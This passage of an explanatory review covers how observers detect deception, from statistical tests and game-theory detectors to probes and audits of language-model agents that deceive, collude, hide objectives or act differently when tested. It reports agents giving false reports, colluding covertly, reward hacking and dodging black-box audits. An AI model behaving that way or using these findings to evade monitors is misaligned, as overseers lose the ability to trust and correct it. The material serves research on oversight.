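All five actions are possible under the hypothesis, so the observer can't reject it outright. But the agent often chose actions that were unlikely under it. Their average probability was 0.26, whereas the expected average would be about 0.45 if the hypothesis were true. An average of 0.26 or less would then occur in fewer than one case in a hundred, which is a good reason to doubt the hypothesis.

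Albrecht and Ramamoorthy turned this idea into a general test. Their program generates actions the agent might have taken if a hypothesis about its behaviour were true, scores them in several ways, and compares the scores with those of the agent's real actions. It rejects the hypothesis if a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The observer can then look for another hypothesis or fall back on a cautious plan, such as the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy recommend combining the result with other evidence before reaching a conclusion.

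Alon and colleagues built a detector on the same principle for the receiver in the ultimatum game. After each round, the receiver simulates how the game might have gone with each type of sender it knows, building up 200 simulated games per type. It then makes two checks.

The receiver first checks whether the sender's offers are typical of the type it appears to be. It compresses the list of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, and does the same with lists simulated for that type. Repetitive lists shrink more than varied ones, so eleven low offers in a row would shrink more than a random sender's offers should. The receiver also checks whether its total reward so far is typical. A deceiver gains by reducing the receiver's reward, so the total should eventually fall below what the receiver would expect from the type the deceiver is imitating.

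Each check has a setting that determines how much variation the receiver tolerates. At 0.1, anything between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated games passes. At 0.3, the range shrinks to the 30th to 70th percentiles. A type that fails either check in any round is permanently excluded. If no type is left, the receiver concludes that it can't model its partner and rejects every offer for the rest of the game.

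Rejecting everything hurts the receiver too, but it can deter the sender. A sender at depth 1 can predict exactly when the detector will go off and knows it will get nothing afterwards. Alon and colleagues gave the sender this knowledge because a detector that works only while secret would be of limited use.

### How well does the detector work?

Deceptive senders still posed as random when the detector was in use, but they had to vary their offers and pay the receiver enough to keep its total within the expected range. In the example that Alon and colleagues describe, with settings of 0.1 for offers and 0.3 for rewards, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Eventually, the sender could stay in disguise only by making offers that no longer benefited it. It then set off the detector and the game ended.

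A smaller ratio doesn't always mean the receiver is better off, since both players can lose. Alon and colleagues therefore tried five settings of each check, ran 50 simulated games for each of the 25 combinations, and measured what the receiver earned. Without a detector, the receiver earned about 0.1 per round against a deceptive sender.

Against the sender with the threshold of a tenth, most combinations of settings improved on this. A loose check on offers and a tighter check on rewards doubled the receiver's earnings to about 0.2. Against the sender with the threshold of a half, the receiver earned more than 0.1 only when both settings were 0.1. Tighter settings required offers that this sender wouldn't make, so the game broke down early and both players earned little. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence, because the sender no longer gains from deceiving. It would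 be a poor result for a receiver who plays only once and needs the money.

The detector also raised false alarms when the sender really was random. The probability of a false alarm during the game was just under one half at the loosest settings and almost 1 at the tightest. Some false alarms are inevitable with this method. If the range for rewards runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, a random sender will fall outside it about 20% of the time in any one round. The receiver never reinstates an excluded type, so one such round is enough to rule out the random type for good.

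These false alarms reduce the receiver's earnings. A receiver who accepts every offer from a random sender earns 0.5 per round on average, but even with the loosest settings the detector cut this to about 0.4. That loss is about as large as the gain against a deceptive sender, where earnings rose from 0.1 to 0.2. On these figures, a receiver facing a mixture of random senders and deceivers with the lower threshold would benefit from the detector only if the deceivers were at least as common as the random senders. Alon and colleagues describe the detector as overly aggressive, and found that no combination of settings was best against all the senders.

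The two checks tend to catch different things. The check on offers was more likely to trigger early in the game, and the check on rewards later. The check on rewards detected deceptive senders more often. A deceiver can vary its actions to look normal, but doing so while still making a profit is harder.

### One level deeper

Reasoning more deeply could remove an agent's need for a detector, but only until it meets an opponent that reasons more deeply still. Alon and colleagues show this with a second game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In each of 12 rounds, one player picks a row and the other picks a column. They play one of two versions of the game, and only the row player knows which. The players see each other's choices, but they don't see their earnings until the end. The table gives the row player's gain.

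| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First version, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second version, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second version, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A row player who expects the column player to choose at random prefers the top row in the first version and the bottom row in the second. A column player at depth 0 uses this to infer the version, then picks the column where nobody gains, the middle one in the first version and the left one in the second. A row player at depth 1 exploits this inference by picking the bottom row in the first version. The column player wrongly concludes that they are playing the second version and picks left, and the row player gains 4.

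A column player at depth 2 recognises the bluff and picks the right-hand column, which gives it 2 at the row player's expense. The row player can't understand this behaviour because its model contains only column players at depth 0. It attributes the unexpected choices to random slips and keeps losing.

With the detector, the row player instead notices that these choices are not typical of any column player it knows. It switches to the top row, which has the best worst case, and the column player's best reply is the middle column. Both then get zero, as they would have if the row player had never bluffed. The players can't see their earnings during this game, so only the check on actions could reveal the problem. The check worked well here partly because an ordinary column player's choices are almost completely predictable, which makes a departure from them much easier to detect than a strange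 offer from a sender who might be choosing at random.

### What an alarm leaves open

Noticing that something is wrong is easier than finding out what the agent wants. Both deceptive senders in the ultimatum game pose as a random sender. An alarm doesn't show which of the two is present, so the receiver doesn't know whether to hold out for half of the money or nearly all of it. Alon and colleagues list as a limitation that their detector can't infer a deceiver's intentions or plans. It therefore responds to every alarm in the same way.

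An alarm doesn't prove deceit either. Suppose one in ten apparently random senders is a deceiver, and the detector flags all the deceivers but also 40% of the truly random senders. Out of 100 senders, it would flag 10 deceivers and 36 random ones, so only 22% of its alarms would be correct. If half of the senders were deceivers, 71% would be correct. To interpret an alarm, the observer needs some idea of how common deception is, and can't learn that from the behaviour that set off the alarm.

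Honest partners can also look unusual for reasons that the simulations leave out. The observer may misjudge how common each type is, or the partner may have made a mistake. The detector even reacts to a partner who is more generous than expected, unless the observer switches that part off. Alon and colleagues point out that ignoring generosity is also risky, because it can be the start of a longer deception. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a measure of how poorly the known types fit the partner's behaviour, which would allow a milder response to a small discrepancy. They also compare an oversensitive detector to paranoia, in which a person sees hostile intent behind harmless behaviour.

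The checks can also miss deception. An agent that imitates an honest type closely enough will pass both, although it then has to give up much of what it hoped to gain. Erratic agents are hard to judge because almost anything they do is within their normal range.

Both detectors are passive, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy acknowledge can be a drawback of theirs. An observer can instead act to make different goals lead to different behaviour. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes an observer that chooses its actions to identify an agent's hidden goal as early as possible. On the street grid, for instance, the observer could close the middle street below (0,6). A walker going to the café would then have to pass to the east, which would reveal his goal at once, or to the west, which would add two steps to his route.

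The closure would expose a walker unwilling to make the detour, but it could make one who takes it more convincing. Masters and Sardina warn that changing a layout to reveal goals sooner can also let an agent start showing a false goal sooner. If the walker goes west, the library's probability rises to 73% after one step, whereas on the open map he could have kept it at 50% without a detour.

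## How well do AI agents detect deceivers in groups?

The receiver in the ultimatum game had only one sender to suspect, but an observer in a group also has to work out who is deceiving it and whether the deceivers are working together. Researchers can study this with hidden-role games, in which each player secretly receives a role, such as loyal team member or spy. Because the researchers know the roles, they can check whether each accusation is correct.

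### Inferring roles from votes and moves

In a simplified version of the board game Avalon, two of the five players are spies, and each knows who the other is. The group votes on which players to send on a mission. Each player on the mission secretly helps or sabotages it, though loyal players always help. Everyone then learns how many players sabotaged it.

Joe is loyal and wants to know which two of the other four are spies. The group votes on sending Kay and Leo on a mission. Mia votes yes and Ned votes no. Kay and Leo go, and exactly one of them sabotages the mission.

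Joe assumes that loyal players support a team half the time, because they don't yet know whom to trust. He also assumes that a spy supports a team with probability 0.8 if it includes a spy and 0.2 if it doesn't, and that a spy on a mission sabotages it with probability 0.8. Joe ignores how Kay and Leo voted, since almost everyone supports a team they are on.

| Possible spies | At the start | After the vote | After the mission |
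|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and Leo | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| Kay and Mia | 17% | 28% | 36% |
| Kay and Ned | 17% | 7% | 9% |
| Leo and Mia | 17% | 28% | 36% |
| Leo and Ned | 17% | 7% | 9% |
| Mia and Ned | 17% | 11% | 0% |

Adding up the pairs, Joe gives Mia a 73% probability of being a spy, Kay and Leo 55% each, and Ned 18%. Mia is his main suspect even though she never went on the mission, and if he accuses her, he has a 27% chance of being wrong.

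The case against Mia depends on her vote, which is easy to fake. If spies voted as loyal players do, the probability that she is a spy would be 45%. Spies have a harder time avoiding sabotage, because they can't win unless missions fail.

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepRole, a program that reasons this way in the full five-player game. It learned by playing against copies of itself, and it uses votes and mission results, not conversation. In online games with mixed teams of people and programs, DeepRole did better than human players both as a teammate and as an opponent. Its win rate doesn't show how often it identified spies correctly, because the rate also reflects how well it hid its own role when it was a spy.

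Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) studied the deceiver's side in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*. In their game, Rescue the General, agents have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side. Some agents received an extra reward for actions that would mislead a Bayesian observer about their role. These agents deceived others and did better at the game. As with depth of mentalising, an observer that expects ordinary opponents is at a disadvantage against an opponent that plans around the observer's inferences.

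### Language models playing Among Us

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had language models play 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us. Crewmates move between rooms to complete tasks, while impostors try to kill them unseen. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss their suspicions for three rounds and then vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and everyone learns that player's role. The crew wins by completing all the tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates.

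The games had four to eight players, in eleven combinations of crewmates and impostors. Llama 3.2, a 2024 model family, controlled every player. The impostors won substantially more often than the crew.

Another language model, Gemini, classified what the players said in meetings. It labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, such as admitting to being near the scene but claiming not to have really seen anything. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods, 0.7% concealed a relevant fact, and Gemini could not classify the rest. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, so vague speech alone would not expose an impostor.

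The type of sentence did not help much either. Nearly everything either side said was a proposal or instruction, such as a suggestion to check a particular room. Factual statements, including explanations and denials, made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said. This difference was statistically reliable but of little use to a player. If one of five players is an impostor, a single factual statement raises the probability that the speaker is the impostor from 20% to 46%, but only about one in 60 of an impostor's statements is factual in this sense.

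Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (correlation 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as impostors becoming more evasive under suspicion. But every ejection requires a meeting, so games with more ejections probably also had more talk of every kind. No form of deception reliably predicted who won.

The amount of discussion didn't predict the winner either, but crews that ejected more players won more often. Some of this link comes from the rules, since a crew wins when it ejects the last impostor. The analysis also counts all ejections together, so it doesn't show how often crews ejected one of their own. Such mistakes can lose the game. If four crewmates face one impostor, a killing followed by a wrongful ejection leaves two against one, and the impostor wins with the next killing.

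### False reports in a relay

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would mislead a partner on its own team. Two simulated drones explored a grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 2 points. In each round, a coordinator sent four target squares to the first drone, which knew their values and had to pass them on to the second. The second drone chose a square, then the first chose from the rest. The drones aimed primarily for a high team score and secondarily for a high score of their own.

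Over eight runs of four rounds, 72 of the first drone's 128 reports were false (56%), with rates from 37.5% to 75% per run. In one round, the squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and −1, and the drone reported 0, 2, 0 and −1. Its partner chose the second square, expecting 2 points but earning 1, and left the third square, worth 2, for the first drone. The team still got the highest possible total, so the false report only changed who earned more.

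Huang and colleagues counted any wrong value as a false report, so some false reports may have been unintentional. But the most common changes, from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2, would help the first drone keep the best squares.

The second drone could not check what it heard, so the experiment measured how often one agent misled another, not how well the other could detect it. In all four rounds of this run, the second drone chose a square that the first had reported as worth 2 but that was actually worth 1. Learning its real score would have given it a clear warning. The check on rewards in the ultimatum game uses the same kind of evidence.

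### Doubts between colleagues

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a workplace in which four employees let their AI agents divide up two tasks. Alice and Carol have each told friends in confidential messages that they refuse to work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them has to work with him. Their agents can read these messages and have instructions to keep them private, while another agent keeps asking for reasons.

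Of 140 agents representing Alice or Carol, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of these misled their colleagues. Forty-one made false claims, such as saying that Alice was well prepared for the other task. The other 66 said only true things but presented a minor consideration as the real reason. Only eight of the false claims were completely made up. Most started from something true, such as a real past project, which made them hard for colleagues to dismiss.

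Taraz and colleagues also looked for signs of suspicion by having a language model read each agent's reasoning, private notes and messages and list every point at which the agent came to believe that another was not being truthful. Agents did doubt their colleagues' stated motives. The researchers also asked whether agents guessed at unstated motives, particularly that someone else was avoiding Bob too.

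The judge recorded whether an agent doubted another, but not whether the doubt was correct. Doubts are also a poor measure of skill here because so many agents mislead. An agent that distrusted every agent working for Alice or Carol would have judged 76% of them correctly without examining anything they said.

A second experiment suggests that comparing an agent's behaviour across situations might give better evidence of deception. A colleague named George asked Alice for help at 4 p.m., the only time Bob was free for a first meeting. When Alice wanted to avoid Bob, in 28 of 70 runs her agent gave the appointment with George as a reason not to work with him. When she did not want to avoid Bob, her agent asked George to move the appointment, or declined it, in 58 of 62 runs. The excuse was therefore misleading, but a colleague who saw only one conversation could not make this comparison.

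But when its colleague Bob offered another time, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped blaming the schedule and said only that it couldn't take the task. That contradicted its earlier excuse but still didn't reveal the real reason.

### Why collusion is harder to spot than a single liar

Agents collude when they secretly work together at others' expense. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have had no contact with one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

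An observer looking for one liar among eight agents has eight suspects. If any two or more of the agents could be colluding, there are 247 possible groups of colluders. Colluders can also support each other's stories, and each of their messages may look harmless on its own.

Ordinary behaviour can look like collusion too. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents queued for a shared computer, and an agent that finished a job could move another to the front. The first agent moved the third in four of six trials and never moved the second. The second was already next in line, so this pattern doesn't by itself show favouritism. The first agent's written reasoning was more revealing, because in several trials it described the move as a way to gain an ally.

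Agents may not need an agreement to keep prices high. Huang and colleagues had three AI sellers offer identical goods that cost 10 to make. In four of 15 runs, prices rose over ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more, though nobody had told the sellers to cooperate. An observer who sees only the prices can't tell whether the sellers have an understanding or each separately expects a price cut to start a price war.

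### Looking inside the models

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) looked for collusion in the models' activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. It used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. The training examples came from committees of four agents, and in some committees two of the agents had secret instructions to push through a bad option.

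The probe scores each agent, and a rule then combines these into one score for the group. One rule takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Suppose the agents in one group score 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0, and those in another score 2.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first rule gives both groups 2.1. The second gives them 1.9 and 1.1, because it scores a group higher when two agents look suspicious than when only one does. No rule was best in every test.

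The researchers then tested the probes on games of blackjack without retraining them. One player counted cards and signalled to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code the two had invented beforehand. The best rule for each of four models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding game scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

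Reading the conversation worked much less well. According to Oxford Engineering, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every run, including the honest ones, when told to look for suspicious behaviour. When given examples of collusion from the committees, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

The probes were less reliable in other settings, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock market manipulation. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest runs, the best rule caught 38% of colluding runs.

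Rose and colleagues also studied collusion that nobody had requested. Pairs of agents had to review each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion, such as approving work it could not verify. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.73, depending on the rule. Agents put the collusion into words in only two of the 229 rounds, so someone reading the transcripts would have missed nearly all of it. The researchers acknowledge that some agents may simply have shown poor judgement.

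### Agents that refuse to collude

In the committees and the blackjack games, the colluders were the only agents instructed to collude, so a probe could identify them by detecting the instruction alone. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested for this by adding agents that received the instruction and refused it.

A probe trained the same way as the Oxford one could not distinguish refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt a second published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of the colluders, 85% of the refusers and 76% of the agents that had a private channel but used it honestly.

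Including refusers among the honest training examples raised the AUROC to 1.00, but the probe relied mostly on text in the prompt. The refusers' prompts contained a sentence stating that they had declined. When the researchers used the probe to score the same public statements without the instructions and private messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

Mohsin and Rahman then gave agents the same instruction and let each decide whether to follow it. A probe trained to separate agents that joined from those that refused had an AUROC of 0.73 even after the researchers removed the instruction, so the activations contain some information about the decision itself. The researchers also trained some agents to have the secret goal and did not mention collusion in the prompts. Probes detected these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, although the probes may have detected some other effect of that training.

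### Comparing votes, talk and internal activity

Mohsin and Rahman compared these monitors on 1,000 attempts at collusion in committees of three to eight agents. The table shows the share of attempts each monitor caught before the committee voted, with false alarms in 1% of the groups that were not colluding.

| What the monitor uses | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Votes | 0% |
| Each member's public position | 5% |
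| Wording of public messages | 20% |
| Two language models reading the discussion | 10% and 25% |
| Activations, Oxford training method | 6% |
| Activations, trained on agents' free choices | 45% |
| Activations, trained with refusers as honest examples | 86% |

The votes are useless here only because nobody has voted yet. After the vote, a rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.99. But the researchers define successful collusion by those votes, and honest agents in these committees rarely choose that option. Actions are strong evidence of collusion only when honest agents rarely take the same actions. In a second task, where groups reviewed computer code, honest groups sometimes approved faulty code, and the same rule caught only 15% of attempts even after the vote.

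Evidence from talk is limited in a different way, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued for the group's secret aim in public before the vote. An observer who tracks only what members argue for has nothing to find in those attempts. Some of the text monitors did better than 5%, presumably by picking up other cues in the wording.

The 86% in the last row comes mostly from recognising the instruction, so 45% is a fairer estimate of how well a probe can detect the decision to collude. If deceivers were rare, many of the probe's alarms would be false, as in the ultimatum game. If one group in 100 were colluding, fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

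## Can a language model's hidden objective be inferred from its outputs?

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose. The monitors in the last section could compare several agents' votes and messages, but an auditor of a single language model may have only its answers. IRL is one way to infer a goal from those answers.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats each prompt as a situation and each completion, the text the model writes in reply, as an action. An episode ends after one completion, so the auditor doesn't need a discount factor or a model of what happens next. The method requires two versions of the language model, from before and after the training under investigation. Both complete the same prompts, and the auditor looks for a reward function that explains why the trained version's completions differ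 from the earlier version's.

As in Abbeel and Ng's method, the reward is a weighted sum of features. Here the features are numbers that a language model computes to represent a text, so a person can't simply read the goal off the weights. The method treats each pair of completions as a choice by the trained model:

P(trained completion preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (its reward − the baseline completion's reward)))

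This is the softmax choice rule for two options, with α in place of β. A simple example sets α to 1 and uses two features that people can understand, rudeness on a scale from 0 to 1 and length in words. On one prompt, the trained model's completion is 0.5 less rude than the baseline's and 10 words shorter. A reward of −2 per unit of rudeness gives this preference a probability of 73%, and so does a reward of −0.1 per word. The auditor can't tell from this pair whether training rewarded politeness or brevity.

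On another prompt, the trained completion is again 0.5 less rude but 10 words longer. The politeness reward still gives 73% and the brevity reward 27%, so this pair multiplies the odds in favour of politeness by 2.7. Five such pairs would raise an auditor's confidence that the reward is politeness from 50% to more than 99%.

### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues tested their method mainly on models they had trained to write less toxic text. The largest had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training reward came from a program that scores toxicity, and the auditor tried to recover that reward from completions of about 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words.

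In the first stage, the auditor estimates a posterior over the reward weights, as in Bayesian IRL. Computing it exactly isn't practical, so the auditor approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight. Wide curves mean that many different rewards still fit the completions.

The second stage tries to narrow the range of rewards that fit the data and checks where the inferred reward is unreliable. The auditor splits the pairs into five rounds and uses the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the range shrank in every round and predictions improved. The inferred reward was also more uncertain for texts further from the training examples, with a correlation of 0.989 between its variance and that distance. Part of that correlation is mathematically expected, because uncertainty about a weight adds more variance to the reward when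 the weight's feature takes an extreme value.

In the third stage, the auditor trains the baseline model on the average of the inferred rewards. If the inferred reward is good enough, the resulting model should resemble the one trained on the real reward. The reward from the first round failed this test because it led to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real reward did.

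The method was less accurate on helpfulness, a vaguer goal than avoiding toxic language. Its predictions of which of two completions the trained model would prefer were correct 72.5% of the time for the 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% for guessing.

A shrinking range of rewards doesn't guarantee that the right one is still inside it. The observer who misunderstood how the walker chose his turns became steadily more certain of the wrong door. Bou and colleagues could check their answer because they knew the training reward, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective wouldn't know it.

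Their models also had no reason to conceal anything, and the effects of the training appeared in ordinary completions. A hidden objective might affect only a few answers, and the auditor's prompts could easily fail to elicit them. The method explains only the differences between the two versions, so it would also miss a goal the baseline already had.

### Auditing models with planted objectives

Researchers test auditors by deliberately training models to have objectives the auditors don't know in advance. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a blind auditing game, set up by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to detect them with varying kinds of access. Methods that read the models' internal activity could recover hidden objectives, but asking the models directly never worked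 under realistic conditions.

Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions and to behave like ordinary assistants otherwise. The models favoured the politician about 70% of the time in test conversations that met those conditions. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning the models and varied how much the auditor knew.

When the auditor didn't know which politician the models favoured, none of 1,350 answers revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew the circumstances that triggered it. Once the auditor knew the politician, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the technique. The same techniques produced no false detections on untrained models.

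An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the circumstances brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models. But the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so such answers were not good evidence of a hidden loyalty. Checking the training data was more effective than questioning the models, because another language model could pick out examples that taught the loyalty.

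In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of objectives. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. A language model acting as an investigator questioned each one and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

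The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary chat alone. Adding the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in ordinary answers. A tendency to defer to users was harder to find, and the investigator identified it through chat in only 17 of 64 audits.

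Tools that read internal activity helped less. The researchers used two methods to train the models not to confess. For models trained with the weaker method, these tools raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and made almost no difference when they had learned it from examples. For models trained with the stronger method, tools that had helped on easier models often made the investigator less successful. Sometimes the investigator had useful evidence but didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

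Every model in this test had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in an ordinary model. The investigator also had ten guesses, which makes success easier than it would be for an auditor who has to name a single objective and act on it.

### False alarms and missed cases

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, measured both kinds of error. They defined ten categories of hidden intention, including covert advertising, emotional manipulation and false claims of authority. They prompted two small models to show these intentions on certain topics and behave normally on others. Language models then judged the resulting 400 answers per category, half of which were manipulative.

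The judge knew which intention to look for in one test, but in another it had to decide whether an answer contained any hidden intention. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to the second test, assuming that one answer in 100 contains a hidden intention.

| Judge | False alarms, intention known | Missed, intention known | False alarms, intention unknown | Missed, intention unknown | Alarms that would be correct |
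|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% | 7% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4 missed almost none of the manipulative answers but flagged two-thirds of the innocent ones, while o3 rarely raised a false alarm but missed half of the manipulative answers. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 when it wasn't told the intention, but missed more manipulative answers. Giving the judges all ten definitions at once helped, but less than telling them which intention to look for. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because an answer could contain a different intention from the one in its label.

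The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the intentions were obvious and each appeared within a single answer. Srivastav and colleagues also found examples of all ten categories in publicly available models, but the categories include vagueness and excessive caution, which a model can show without aiming to influence the user.

### Comparing explanations with a base model

The judges had to decide from an answer's wording whether it was manipulative. An auditor can instead estimate how likely the answer would be if the model had a particular objective, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) estimates this likelihood with a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained to act as an assistant.

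In the main test, an assistant answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change in a shop. Its secret instructions told it that it wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity here, so it should be helpful. Amram removed every answer that looked suspicious, which left ordinary advice.

The base model then calculated the probability of each answer twice, once after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and once after a neutral description. The evidence from each answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A single answer usually gave weak evidence. For example, a secretly harmful assistant was only about twice as likely to give one piece of advice about a lazy colleague in a group assignment as an assistant that secretly wanted to be the user's friend. Amram therefore added up the evidence from 30 answers.

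| AUROC with 30 answers | Base model | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly harmful or no secret instructions | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secretly harmful or secretly friendly | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The assistant that wrote the answers did even worse as a judge in the first comparison, with an AUROC of 0.36. A base model from a different developer reached 0.82, so the method doesn't require the exact base model behind the assistant. With six possible sets of instructions, the original base model picked the right one 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

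As in goal recognition, the auditor still needs a list of candidate objectives. Amram instead tried a general description of an assistant with an unspecified hidden intention. This identified the harmful assistant well, but it also flagged an assistant that had only been instructed to love owls and show it. The general description seems to detect special instructions of some kind, much as the collusion probes detected instructions rather than the decision to follow them.

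Amram reports how well the method ranks answers, but not how many false alarms it would raise at a chosen threshold. The scores also overstate the strength of the evidence, so an auditor can't convert them directly into a posterior. Amram also trained new models on the harmful assistant's filtered answers, then questioned them without any secret instructions. The base model could still identify these new models (AUROC 0.94), although they behaved no more harmfully than models trained on ordinary answers. A detectable trace of an objective therefore doesn't show that the model will act on it.

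### Training a model to admit its objective

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make direct questions more useful. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In half of the exchanges the assistant gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it then honestly said whether its answer was right. The training never mentioned hidden objectives.

They then gave the model four longer tasks with secret instructions. In one, the instructions told it to book flights for a group, to choose a particular airline even when its flights were far more expensive, and to keep this preference confidential. Before the training, the model denied having a hidden objective every time. After it, direct questions identified hidden objectives almost perfectly (F1 of 0.98), with false alarms in 0% to 1% of cases. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of an objective's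 details, depending on the task.

The model reported what it had been instructed to do, whether or not it had succeeded. An objective a model acquires in training may be harder to report, because the prompt doesn't state it. Learning to detect lies also doesn't always carry over to new situations. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models on examples of other models' lies. In unfamiliar cases, these detectors were barely better than models that were only instructed to look for lies, and larger models given the same kind of instructions often beat them.

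### When a model can recognise a test

All these audits assume that the model's behaviour during the audit says something about its behaviour elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, weakens that assumption. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that in some circumstances no behavioural test can distinguish a model that always behaves as intended from one that does so only when it recognises a test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

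- The tests cover only a finite set of interactions.
- A model can respond to cues that are more common in tests than in ordinary use.
- Two of the possible models behave identically in every tested interaction but differently in some others.

The proof compares the records that the two models could produce. The probability of a record depends on the prompts the tester chooses, the cues in them and the model's probability of giving each answer. In the tests, all of these are the same for both models, so every possible record is equally likely under either. By Bayes' rule, seeing the record therefore can't change the odds of which model produced it.

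Testing can still be worthwhile. Suppose an auditor initially gives a model an 80% chance of always behaving well, a 15% chance of behaving badly even in tests and a 5% chance of behaving well only in tests. If the model passes tests that would certainly expose open misbehaviour, the chance that it always behaves well rises to 94%, and the chance that it behaves well only in tests rises to 6%. The ratio between these two chances is still 16 to 1, and more tests of the same kind would not change it.

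Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with two simulated agents crossing a bridge over lava. The bridge always has guardrails in the tests but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent is always careful, and the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other agent 0.008%. In ordinary use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other agent 48%.

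The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, which is that a model that passes every test and misbehaves elsewhere is possible, not that training is likely to produce one. One objection is that training favours simpler models that behave the same everywhere. In reply, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to give one label when its prompt announced a test and another when it didn't. The model did this perfectly with the wording used in training, which shows that such a model can exist. But it was trained to do this on purpose, so the result is little evidence of how often it happens by accident.

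The model also became unreliable when the prompts were reworded without changing their meaning. It gave the intended label in only 16% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds of them. An auditor who varies the tests may therefore notice that something is wrong, at least with a model as crude as this one.

Making tests harder to recognise limits how differently a model can behave in them. If tests and ordinary use are equally common, Santos-Grueiro shows that

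difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × I)

Here I measures how much the available cues reveal about whether an interaction is a test. If they reveal nothing, I is zero and the model must behave the same way on average whether or not it is being tested. If I is 0.01, the frequency of any behaviour can differ between the two settings by at most 14 percentage points. I is roughly 0.01 when the best possible guess from the cues is right 57% of the time. A 14-point difference would still be far too large if the behaviour were dangerous.

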